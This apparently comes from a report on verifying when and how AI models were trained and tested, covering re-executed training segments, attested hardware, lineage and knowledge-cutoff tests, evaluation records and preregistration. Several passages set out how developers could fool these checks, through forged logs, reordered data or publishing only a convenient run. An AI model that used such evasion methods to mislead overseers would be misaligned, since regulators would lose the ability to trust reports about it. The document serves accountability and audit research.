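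The protocol can handle data that arrive in large batches by using a new seed for each batch. A developer could hash each batch of attempts in the same way before training on it. But the developer would already know the current weights, so it could choose or alter the attempts to suit them. The protocol's protection depends on the developer having to commit to the data without that knowledge.

A developer could still commit beforehand to the tasks, the scoring program and the random numbers used to generate the model's text. The verifier could then regenerate some of the attempts. But hardware noise might change a single word, and everything after it could be different, so the verifier would need a way to tell which differences came from noise alone. Shavit found no obvious way to extend advance commitment to this kind of training.

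### How many segments should the verifier repeat?

If a share *s* of the segments is false and the verifier repeats *k* random ones, it will find at least one false segment with a probability of about

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 1% of the segments are false and the verifier repeats 300 segments, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching the developer.

| Share of false segments | Random segments needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
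|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on the length of the run, as long as it has many more segments than the verifier repeats. If a run has 30,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes 1% of the original computing. The 90-day run described earlier, with a checkpoint every three hours, has only 720 segments. If seven of those were false, the verifier would need to repeat 250 segments, or about 35% of the run, for a 95% chance of including at least one false one.

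Shorter segments would need less computing but more storage. To divide 90 days into 30,000 segments, the developer would have to save a checkpoint, including the optimiser state, about every four minutes. At 10 TB each, the checkpoints would fill 300,000 TB. Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier pick a long segment, which the developer then reruns on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier picks one of the resulting shorter segments, and the process repeats until a segment is short enough for the verifier to rerun. This might save both storage and computing, but it was only a proposal.

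The formula assumes that a false segment always fails when the verifier repeats it and that the developer cannot predict which segments will be checked. The verifier should therefore draw the segments, for instance using a public random value, only after the developer has committed to the whole run. Sampling is also poor at finding isolated lies. If the developer falsified one segment out of 30,000, 300 random checks would find it only 1% of the time.

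### SciCheck and the question of scale

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this arithmetic on real training runs. Its system is meant for scientists who verify each other's work. One scientist publishes a complete plan for a run, trains the model, and commits to the checkpoints from each pass through the data with a single Merkle root. The verifier trains a reference model under the same plan, compares statistics from the two runs, then repeats ten random segments of 50 steps each.

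Nguyen and colleagues trained three kinds of small network in 2,700 runs. SciCheck rejected every run in which the scientist had tampered with the updates or corrupted the training data. Partly invented runs were harder to catch. SciCheck accepted 31% to 47% of runs that were 10% invented, depending on the network, 2% to 4% of those that were 30% invented, and none that were half invented. The formula predicts pass rates of at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% for ten segments, so the results fit reasonably well.

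The statistical detectors added little to the check that repeats training segments. None of them could tell invented runs from honest ones, because the invented runs used figures copied from genuine training. Repeating the segments alone worked as well as the full system for two of the networks and slightly better for the third. Repeating the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per run, while the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mostly because of the reference run. A regulator with a limited budget would do better to spend it on repeating segments.

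Hardware noise was still a problem. For the image classifier, the permitted error ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during a segment, depending on the verifier's own test run. One only partly genuine segment passed because its error of 58% was below the 65% limit. SciCheck also rejected about 3% of the honest classifier runs because of the repeated segments.

SciCheck has two gaps that matter for any similar scheme. It reveals its selections after each pass, so a scientist who has seen all ten knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. It also doesn't require each segment to begin where the previous one ended, or the last one to end at the submitted model. Unless the verifier checks this, a scientist could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues had not built the public ledger of commitments or tested the scheme against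 forgers who design their logs to survive re-execution.

All these experiments were much smaller than frontier training runs. The largest network in the SciCheck tests had about 500,000 weights, and Llama-3.1-405B has 800,000 times as many. The Llama model is also about 3,300 times the size of the GPT-2 model on which Choi and colleagues tried their falsifications. The difference in computation is larger. By a common rule of thumb, the GPT-2 run needed about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, while Shavit gives 2.56 × 10²⁴ for PaLM, a Google model from 2022, which is nearly 400,000 times as many. The sampling formula holds at any scale, but how much noise builds up across thousands of chips, and how large a falsification it could hide, would have to be measured on a large run.

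### Letting the chip vouch for the run

Hardware attestation would avoid repeating the work. A chip built for this holds a private key that the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read. When the chip loads a program, its built-in software hashes the program. After the run, the chip signs a statement containing that hash and the hashes of the inputs and outputs. The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate for the key. The verifier doesn't need to allow for noise, because the signed output hash identifies the exact weights the chip produced.

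Atlas, the Intel prototype described earlier, takes a similar approach, but its designers tested it only on a small scale. Shavit proposes a lighter method for large runs. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, each chip would pause and record a hash of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would later have to produce a transcript that explains those weights. The developer would not choose when the hashes were recorded, and the verifier would check the transcript between them by re-running the training.

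Shavit warns that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, and a developer with its own data centre has that access. He therefore proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips for damage, because most such attacks leave marks that are very hard to hide.

Even an intact chip may have no reliable source for the calendar date. It can count the time since it was switched on, but it normally gets the date from the computer around it, which the developer controls. The signature on an attestation does not show when it was signed either. A developer could train a model in November, keep the signed attestation and present it in March as new.

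The regulator can prevent this by sending a fresh random number when training starts and requiring the chip to include it in the signed statement, which then cannot be older than the number. The developer has an outside service timestamp the statement as soon as the run ends, to show that it is no newer than claimed. As with test results, the random number must be part of the run itself, or it would date only the signature.

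Shavit's design could establish the times more precisely. In one version, the chip sends each hash to a server that the verifier trusts, and cannot continue until the server confirms receipt. The server's records then show the latest time those weights could have been created. If the chip also recorded the dataset's hash before training, the two records show that the developer settled on the data before producing those weights.

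### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cryptography could in principle replace both the repeated training and the trusted chip. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For training, the statement would be that certain weights result from running a stated program on a dataset with a given hash. The developer could keep the data, and possibly the weights, secret. The verifier would not need similar hardware. Because the proof covers every step, a small lie would be as hard to hide as a large one.

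The obstacle is the amount of computation required, since the developer has to translate every arithmetic operation into a form the proof system can handle. Fang and colleagues reported in 2022 that cryptographers had made relatively little progress in proving that training was done correctly. In 2023, Shavit judged that the related methods for training models jointly and for proving a model's answers were too inefficient for cutting-edge training runs. Choi and colleagues called cryptographic proofs of training impractically slow, so they turned to statistical tests that offer no guarantee.

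## Can a model's age or ancestry be read from the model itself?

Repeating parts of a training run requires a log, and the developer may have lost it, may refuse to share it, or may have written it after the run. A finished model still carries some traces of its past. It can describe certain events, its weights resemble those of the model it came from, and it predicts recent training data slightly better than older data. Investigators can look for these traces without a lineage record, though some tests require the training data or a set of related models.

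### Knowledge as a lower bound

If a model without internet access can correctly report details of an event that nobody could have predicted, its training continued after that event. Suppose a developer claims to have finished checkpoint A on 3 March, but A can give the scores of ten football matches played on 20 March, even when it is offline. A's weights must then be newer than the developer claims.

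The *knowledge cutoff* that developers publish is a poorer guide. It normally gives the date of the newest training data, and most of the data may be much older. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well models predicted each month's text. They call the month whose text a model predicts best its *effective cutoff*.

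Three of the models were trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their effective cutoff was also March 2020. Another model, RedPajama, was trained on data that included a copy from March 2023, but it best predicted the mid-2019 versions of articles. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text was from before 2023. Recent collections of web pages contain many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates often misses copies with small differences.

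This method requires the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word, but Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, needed only written answers. They asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events since 2021, and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Dates after which answers got worse |
|---|---|---|
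| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Two dates for one model may reflect separate stages of training. Asking the model for its own cutoff doesn't help. When asked, Grok-4 output November 2023 and GPT-OSS-120B output September 2021.

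Even a correct lower bound on a model's date can be months too early. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, five months after its knowledge of the news ended. In the invented example, checkpoints A and B might have exactly the same knowledge of the news, because further training on computer tasks adds none.

An investigator might instead test whether a model had seen a particular document, such as one of the 30 break-in tasks in dataset 8. But *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites research in which such tests barely beat guessing on models trained on the Pile. Studies that reported better results had compared training texts with unseen texts from a different period, so their tests may have detected the difference in period rather than whether the model had seen a text.

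### Why missing knowledge does not show that a model is old

A developer can train a new model on old text, so a model judged only by its knowledge can seem much older than it is. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several such models, including TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion weights and learned only from English text written before 1913. The ChronoGPT series has a model for each year from 1999 to 2024, so that researchers can test financial forecasts without giving the model knowledge of the future. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports that versions trained to follow instructions gave 67 correct answers out of 83 about US presidents within the period of each model's data, and no correct answers about later presidents.

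Keeping all newer text out of a model's training data is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". One such phrase is better evidence of a model's age than hundreds of wrong answers.

A model's answers may also make its training data seem older than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions about events after December 2024, and developers sometimes train models to refuse questions about events after the stated cutoff. *ViAdminShift* (2026) found that most models that gave up-to-date answers when a question named Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform gave the old answer when the question didn't name it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that the same model's answers can be up to date on some facts and years behind on others. An investigator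 should therefore ask about many facts and word the questions in several ways.

### Are two models related?

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, look for common ancestry in the weights. The neurons in a layer can swap places without changing the model's answers. If two developers start from different random weights, there is no reason to expect neuron 17 in one model to resemble neuron 17 in the other. But further training leaves a model's neurons in their places.

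The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same position in both models. The result is a *p-value*, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B, which gave 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the software to represent. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Meta had used for Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

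Comparing the models' answers was much less reliable. By that measure, CodeLlama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models were.

A developer could therefore defeat the simple test by shuffling the units. A more robust version compares two sets of weights that the developer would have to shuffle in the same way to keep the model's answers unchanged. It pairs the two models' units using each set separately, then checks whether the pairings agree. It still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 after Zhu and colleagues retrained from scratch a large block in any one of its 32 layers. It doesn't give exact p-values, but it behaved as expected on the 141 pairs of unrelated models.

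Both versions count models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one was trained to imitate the other's answers. Neither version shows which model came first. If two models are related, either could be the parent, or both could descend from a third.

### Which model came first?

Finding the direction requires something that changes in a predictable way during training. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, use the number of extreme weights. They measure it with *kurtosis*, which they calculate for each layer and add up:

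k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is a weight, μ is the layer's average weight, and E means the average over the layer. The fourth power gives extreme weights a large influence. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis usually rises while a model trains on general data and falls while it specialises in a narrow task.

The method first links the models whose weights are closest, then uses kurtosis to decide which model in each pair is the parent. For 105 image models in five families, it found 94% of the links and their directions. It also recovered all but one of the links among five versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but the researchers had to reverse the kurtosis rule because each version had received further general training.

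An investigator can therefore tell which model is the parent only by knowing which kind of training took place. A developer that described general training as specialised would make the child look like the parent. It could also try to alter the few extreme weights on which the score depends, although routine compression had little effect on accuracy, which fell by only 4% when Horwitz and colleagues set 90% of the weights to zero.

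In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) infer which model descends from which without using the weights. Training on a task makes a model assign higher probabilities to the right answers, and its descendants inherit much of this improvement. If one model has improved on legal questions and another on both legal questions and programming, the second is more likely to be the child. The method compares all possible pairs and chooses the family tree that fits best overall.

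Across 25 small family trees, Ogawa and colleagues used the actual training examples to identify the right parent 74% of the time, compared with at most 17% by guessing. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) objects to an earlier method because dishonest publishers are unlikely to disclose their training data, and the same problem arises here. Ogawa's method also assumes that the investigator knows the original model and every task, and has every model in the tree. The last assumption fails if a checkpoint between A and B has been deleted. Neither Horwitz's method nor Ogawa's fully handles models made by merging two parents.

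### Traces of training order

The memorisation tests of Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud compare saved checkpoints. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that traces of the order of a model's training data can be detected in the final model without comparing earlier checkpoints. They call this memory "palimpsestic", after parchment on which older writing shows through the new.

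The test takes a random sample of training texts, measures how well the model predicts each one, and checks whether it better predicts texts that came later in the training order. If the developer shuffled the texts randomly, an unrelated model should show no such pattern, whatever it learned from. The correlation is only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test may need millions of tokens.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, two families with public training data. All but six gave p-values of at most 1 in 100 million. The trace was still detectable in an OLMo model that had been trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, although the test then needed 256 million tokens. Further training left a much weaker trace in three small models, but it also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text, so removing the trace completely may ruin a model.

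The test also exposed an apparent error in the documentation of Pythia-2.8b-deduped. The model was supposedly trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its pattern of memorization matched the order of the original version (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). The developer had published both orders, so outsiders could discover the discrepancy without repeating any training.

The test assumes that nobody chose the order of the training texts in the log after seeing the finished model. A dishonest developer could measure how well the model predicts each text and list the best-predicted texts last, and this false log would pass. The developer could not choose the order this way if it had to come from a hash of the whole dataset, as in Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's protocol.

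An investigator who can give the model arbitrary prompts doesn't need its output probabilities, because they can be estimated from its answers. Text that somebody else generated is much harder to use. One version of the test looked for phrases that the text shared with each part of the training data, and needed 6.4 million tokens to reach a typical p-value of 0.002. A second version repeated the last 2% of training with the data in different orders and needed only 320 tokens, but this was on tiny models. The second version stopped working well once the model had been trained further on 1% as many documents as in the original run.

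### When did the model learn something?

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found a different trace in a model's *activations*, the internal values it computes while reading. They trained a small Llama model on six groups of facts about famous people under invented names, one group after another. When they later asked the model about these people, the average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A simple classifier could distinguish people in the first group from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people the classifier had not seen before.

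Training for 30 more passes on all the groups mixed together reduced the accuracy to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues disrupted the order more by retraining the model on one of the older groups. That group moved to the most recent position, and the order of the others sometimes reversed. The activations therefore seem to reflect mainly when the model was last trained on the data. A developer that wanted to hide that dataset 8 came after dataset 7 could train on dataset 7 again.

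The method is a long way from practical use. To train the classifier, an investigator would need the model's weights and some data whose order is already known. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, on models of up to 8 billion weights. The classifier also did much worse at determining when the model had seen a particular training question. Its accuracy on that task was about 60%, and the signal disappeared after mixed training.

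### Contradicting a claim without supplying a date

The table applies these methods to four false claims that a developer might make.

| False claim | Evidence against it | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| "We finished this checkpoint on 3 March" | The model knows about unpredictable events after that date | Text answers |
| "We trained B from scratch" | The units of B match those of A | Both sets of weights |
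| "A descends from B" | Kurtosis or inherited skills point the other way | Weights and the kind of training, or output probabilities and the training tasks |
| "The model read the data in this order" | Its memory follows a different order | Both orders, the data, and output probabilities or many answers |

Only the first kind of evidence gives a calendar date, and that is the earliest date the model could have been made. A latest date has to come from someone outside the developer. For example, if a customer downloaded a model on 5 March and tests show that it descended from A, then A must have existed by that day, even if the developer kept no record of it.

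## How can an evaluation result be tied to one model and one date?

Training leaves traces in a model's weights, but running a test doesn't change them. Nobody can tell from checkpoint A how many of the 100 break-in tasks it completed, or whether anyone ever tested it. To tie a result to a model, whoever runs the test has to record at the time exactly which model they tested and under what conditions.

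### What the record has to contain

| Item | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Root hash of the checkpoint, with its configuration and tokeniser | The developer releases B and cites the score of A |
| Tasks | Hash of the complete task set, and the number of tasks | Somebody drops or rewords the hardest tasks |
| Prompts and tools | Exact prompts, tools, surrounding software, and limits on time and text | A weak set-up makes a capable model look harmless |
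| Safeguards | Which filters and other protections were on | A refusal counts as an inability |
| Runs | How many the staff planned, started and finished | The developer reports only the lowest of five scores |
| Grader | Scoring rules, and the version of any model that applies them | A new grader gives the same answers a different score |
| Transcripts | Hash of every transcript, including those of failed runs | Nobody can grade the answers again |
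| Time | Outside evidence of when the test began and ended | The developer presents an old test as new, or a late one as early |

The record can stay private. If the developer timestamps a Merkle root over the transcripts, it can later show an investigator one disputed transcript without revealing the others.

Even without any bad intent, a reported score may not come from the released model. Pan (2026), in *ConvMemory v2*, describes a small model that ranks search results from stored conversations. Its headline score of 0.656 is an average over five training runs whose checkpoints nobody saved. Pan later used the same recipe to export a checkpoint for publication, and acknowledges that the headline score is therefore an estimate for the method, not a measurement of the file people download.

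### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed rules for reporting such tests. It is a voluntary standard for the reports that developers publish with their models. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Version 1 covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though they expect it would be easy to extend to fields such as cybersecurity. A report can earn minimum or full credit for each rule.

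To meet the minimum on model versions, a report must do three things:

- state which versions of the model the developer tested, and label them in each evaluation;
- say whether any of them was identical to the released version;
- say whether each version had all the safeguards of the released model, or fewer.

If the developer tested only earlier or alternative versions, full credit also requires an estimate of how their capabilities differ from the released model's. In the invented example, the developer would have to say that it tested A and released B, and estimate how much more B could do. It could do this by running both on another benchmark or describing the extra training. A brief description in words is enough, so "B is somewhat better at computer tasks" might earn full credit even if no one had measured the difference.

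STREAM's model answer identifies versions of a fictional model, Apex 2.7, by date and time. It gives 1/11/2024 for the version without safeguards, 15/12/2024 for the final one and 1/20/2025 for the release. The second date puts the day first and the third puts the month first, so a reader cannot tell whether the version without safeguards dates from 1 November or 11 January. The times also have no time zone. A hash would avoid these problems, and an outsider with access to the files could check it.

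Under a separate rule, the report must state which safeguards were active in each test and whether the testers tried to get around them. If a model refuses to answer questions about pathogens, its low score is weak evidence of what it could do for someone who bypassed the refusal. But McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher with its safeguards than without them in two tests, possibly because the training that removed them had damaged the model.

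Readers cannot tell from a well-known benchmark's name alone which tasks a model was given. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, it made them open-ended so the test would be harder and more realistic. OpenAI disclosed the change, but a reader who saw only the name might have compared the score with results from the original version.

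STREAM also asks developers to state the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. The standard assesses how clearly developers report their tests, so a false report could earn full marks.

### Two checkpoints called Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

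The difference between checkpoints affects comparisons with other models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview therefore either matched GPT-5.5 or succeeded twice as often, depending on which checkpoint is compared.

Two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, which confused people at the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some commentators saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they were looking at tests of an "early" internal checkpoint. They were right about that checkpoint, but participants in Project Glasswing, a limited release to outsiders, received the much stronger "April" version.

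Ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to establish that the newer one is better at this attack. If the two were equally good, chance would split nine successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

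The newer checkpoint also did better in AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. But if the older checkpoint had also had ten attempts and the two were equally capable, a gap this large would arise by chance about 21% of the time. The newer checkpoint is probably stronger, given the other benchmarks Epoch AI considered, but these two results alone would not prove it.

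The set-up can also change a score. In the April test, AISI allowed 100 million tokens and found that performance kept improving up to that limit. A reader therefore has to know that both tests used the same token limit before attributing a higher score to the checkpoint.

### From the tested model to the one that answers

Even a perfect evaluation record describes only the model that was tested. A customer also needs a *chain of custody*, an unbroken, checkable link from that model to the one users receive. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for such a chain at nine companies that offer their own models over the internet (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21), and also examined seven hosting services that run other companies' models. A "silent update" is a change that affects how a deployed system behaves and that the provider does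 not disclose.

One person answered 29 questions about each of nine developers, using public documents and ordinary customer access. The questions were fixed before scoring and included whether a safety report names the exact version tested and whether customers can choose a version that will not change. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

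Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, and six compare successive versions, so a lack of testing does not explain the low scores. Abraham and Bucknall found no complete chain of custody at any of the nine.

| Link | What they found | What would mend it |
|---|---|---|
| From the safety report to an exact version | Only Anthropic names a fixed version, and not for every result | The checkpoint's root hash beside each score |
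| From the version name to the files | Five of nine document names that stay fixed; two publish a list of what their changeable names currently refer to | Version names made from a hash of the files |
| From the files to the system that answers | None offers outsiders a way to check | Attested hardware or cryptographic proofs, both described below |

OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example of the first break. Its system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can select a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not say which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closer with Claude Opus 4.7, whose system card states that Anthropic tested the final released version. However, some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. That is a sensible way to look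 for danger, but it doesn't measure the released model alone.

DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" stayed available under the same name for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A customer who read a safety test of the first release could have been using the tenth.

The third link is the hardest to establish, because a customer who receives only the model's answers cannot hash its weights. The reply may include a version name, but that also comes from the provider. The provider may also change the instructions it adds to each prompt, or the filters around the model, while the weights stay the same. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Fully identifying the deployed system therefore requires hashes of the instructions and filters as well as the weights.

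Replicate, a hosting service, names each model version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that fixed identifiers are technically feasible. This practice repairs the second link, but customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version they asked for.

Outsiders could at least repeat the published tests and look for differences, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that prohibit benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that might cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for testing in the public interest. They also want providers to log every change to prompts, filters and other components, and to retest the system if its capabilities shift by more than a set amount.

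The study measures what companies disclose, and some may well keep complete records internally. Much of its evidence dates from May 2026, and the market is changing quickly.

### Reporting one run out of several

If an evaluation record omits the number of runs, the developer can mislead readers by running the test several times and publishing only the run it likes best. For a test of dangerous capabilities, that is usually the run with the lowest score. The developer can do this even if the record has everything else in the table at the start of this section, including correct hashes for the model, tasks and grader, and transcripts dated by a timestamp authority.

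Suppose checkpoint A completes 20 of the 100 tasks on average, so each run has a roughly even chance of reaching the threshold of 20. The chance that all five runs reach it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the developer has about a 97% chance of having at least one run below the threshold to publish. If success on each task is independent of the others, the lowest of the five scores will average about 15, which looks comfortably below the threshold.

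More generally, if each run reaches the threshold with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* runs stays below it is 1 − pⁿ.

| Chance that one run reaches the threshold | One run | Five runs | Twenty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | more than 99.9% |
| 80% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% |

If a model reaches the threshold in 19 out of 20 runs, a developer who runs the evaluation 20 times will probably get at least one reassuring result below it. The timestamp on that run is genuine, but it may give readers more confidence in a misleading number.

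Committing to several thresholds and revealing only the convenient one, as described earlier, has the same effect. A developer could also choose whichever prompts, graders or checkpoints give a convenient result. McCaslin and colleagues cite findings that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular public benchmark, and warn that similar problems might arise in safety testing.

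Reporting the highest score as well as the average, as STREAM recommends for most tests, removes part of the incentive. For dangerous capabilities, the highest score is often more relevant, since one usable set of instructions may be enough to cause harm. But readers still need to know that the developer took the maximum over all its runs.

### Registering the test in advance

Medicine and the social sciences have long dealt with this problem through *preregistration*, in which researchers file their plan before they collect any data. A developer could do the same in five steps:

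1. It writes a plan that fixes the checkpoint, the task set, the safeguards, the grader, the number of runs, the threshold and the way it will combine the scores. The plan also states what will happen to runs that crash.
2. It has the plan timestamped and enters it in a log that outsiders watch, under one identity and one test number, so that they can count any rival plans.
3. It logs each run when it starts, before anyone can know the score.
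4. It logs the hash of the transcripts and the score when the run ends.
5. It reports every run in the log, and explains any departure from the plan.

The third step exposes selective reporting. If the log shows five starts and the report gives one score, a reader can ask about the other four. If the developer logged only finished runs, it could abandon a run that was going badly and the log would have no record of it.

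These entries also date the test. Suppose an outside witness countersigns the log after the plan and again after the last result, and each run depends on a public random value that did not exist when the developer wrote the plan. The test must then have taken place between the two signatures.

None of this prevents the developer from trying the tasks beforehand without logging the run. It could run them on another machine in February, find that A completes 18, and register a threshold of 20 on 1 March. Its log would contain no trace of the earlier run. The best protection is for an outside body to withhold the tasks from the developer until it has received the plan. Later tests would need new tasks, because the developer would have seen the old ones.

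STREAM partly addresses this question. A report must state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer registered these criteria beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. In STREAM's example, a developer sends its criteria to the British and American government institutes for AI testing. Read literally, the rule only requires a report to state whether the developer registered its criteria, so a report that truthfully says the developer did not might also earn full credit.

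A randomised experiment from August 2026 shows how the cryptographic parts work together. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian (2026) asked two OpenAI models to turn written theories into small programs, to test whether the two models' programs would be more alike when each theory was written as labelled instructions than when it was written as ordinary prose.

Panossian completed the plan, including 27 criteria that the results had to meet, on 4 August and sealed it with an RFC 3161 timestamp and three OpenTimestamps commitments. Sixteen random bits then came from a value that NIST's public beacon published after the plan was sealed. Each bit decided which of two otherwise matched slots received the instructions and which received the prose. The experiment sent 320 requests to two fixed, dated model versions.

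The result was negative. Panossian analysed two sets of tests in two ways each, and only 19 of the 108 resulting checks passed. One measure in one analysis showed a statistically significant effect, even after correction for the number of tests. A researcher without a registered plan could have made that effect the main finding of a paper, but Panossian reported it as a single result in a study that had failed by its own criteria.

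The disclosed deviations were minor. Three parts of the second analysis had to run again because a check of the stored timestamp files took too long. A counter that allowed only one attempt then marked the whole stage as invalid, although all 320 answers were intact. Panossian left the invalid mark in the record and explained it.

Panossian also stated the experiment's limits. Even a positive result would have applied only to this method of turning theories into programs, and would not have shown that the programs represented the theories faithfully. The analysis also relied on assumptions that could not be tested with the data, for example that no request affected the answer to another.

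The seals show that the plan existed before the random bits did, but not that it was the only plan. The study followed an earlier version that had failed for technical reasons, and readers have only Panossian's word that nobody had looked at the outcomes by then. The bits make it hard to pass off old answers as new, because a guessed assignment has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching the real one. But a dishonest researcher could collect both versions of every slot beforehand, with 640 requests instead of 320, and keep the half that matched. OpenAI's records of when the requests arrived could rule this out.

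### Running the test inside attested hardware

Even with registration and logging, the developer still reports the score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) removes that step by having an *enclave*, a protected area of a computer, produce and sign the score. Intel's Atlas prototype runs training code in a similar enclave.

The developer encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts the test program and tasks, so that only the enclave can open them and neither party sees the other's files. The enclave hashes the model, program and tasks, runs the test, and has the hardware sign a statement that links the hashes to the score. The statement then goes into a transparency log.

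The design could also close the last gap in the chain of custody, between the model that was tested and the one that answers users. Users would send their questions to a model inside another enclave, which would not start if the model's hash differed from the one in the log. Each answer would come with a signed statement tying it to the tested model and its score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service with Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

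| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7, which matches the comparison between the ordinary processor and the graphics chip. Most of the extra cost comes from doing without graphics chips, and the enclave roughly doubles the cost of using an ordinary processor. They estimate that using graphics chips that support this kind of protection could cut the overhead to about five times, but they had not built such a version. At the time, the protection also did not extend across several graphics chips, and the largest models need more than one.

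AISI limited the Mythos test to 100 million tokens, which the prototype would take about 20 months to generate. An attack simulation would also need its whole network of target machines inside the enclave, or a separate way to verify them.

Schnabl and colleagues rounded the model's weights to 4 bits to fit it into the enclave. Its general knowledge score dropped from 58.9% to 51.4%, probably partly because of the rounding and partly because of a difference in how much text the model could process. Their protocol lets a developer test the rounded model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the rounded model was made from the full one. That statement is true, but the rounded model might stay below a dangerous-capability threshold that the full model crosses.

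Users also have to trust the hardware maker. In the prototype, this is Amazon, which also runs the cloud service. The signed statement covers only one run, and the design does not protect against attackers who cut the connection. A developer could therefore start the enclave five times and block four of the results before they reached the log. To prevent this, the enclave would have to log the start of each run and wait for confirmation before opening the tasks.

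### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

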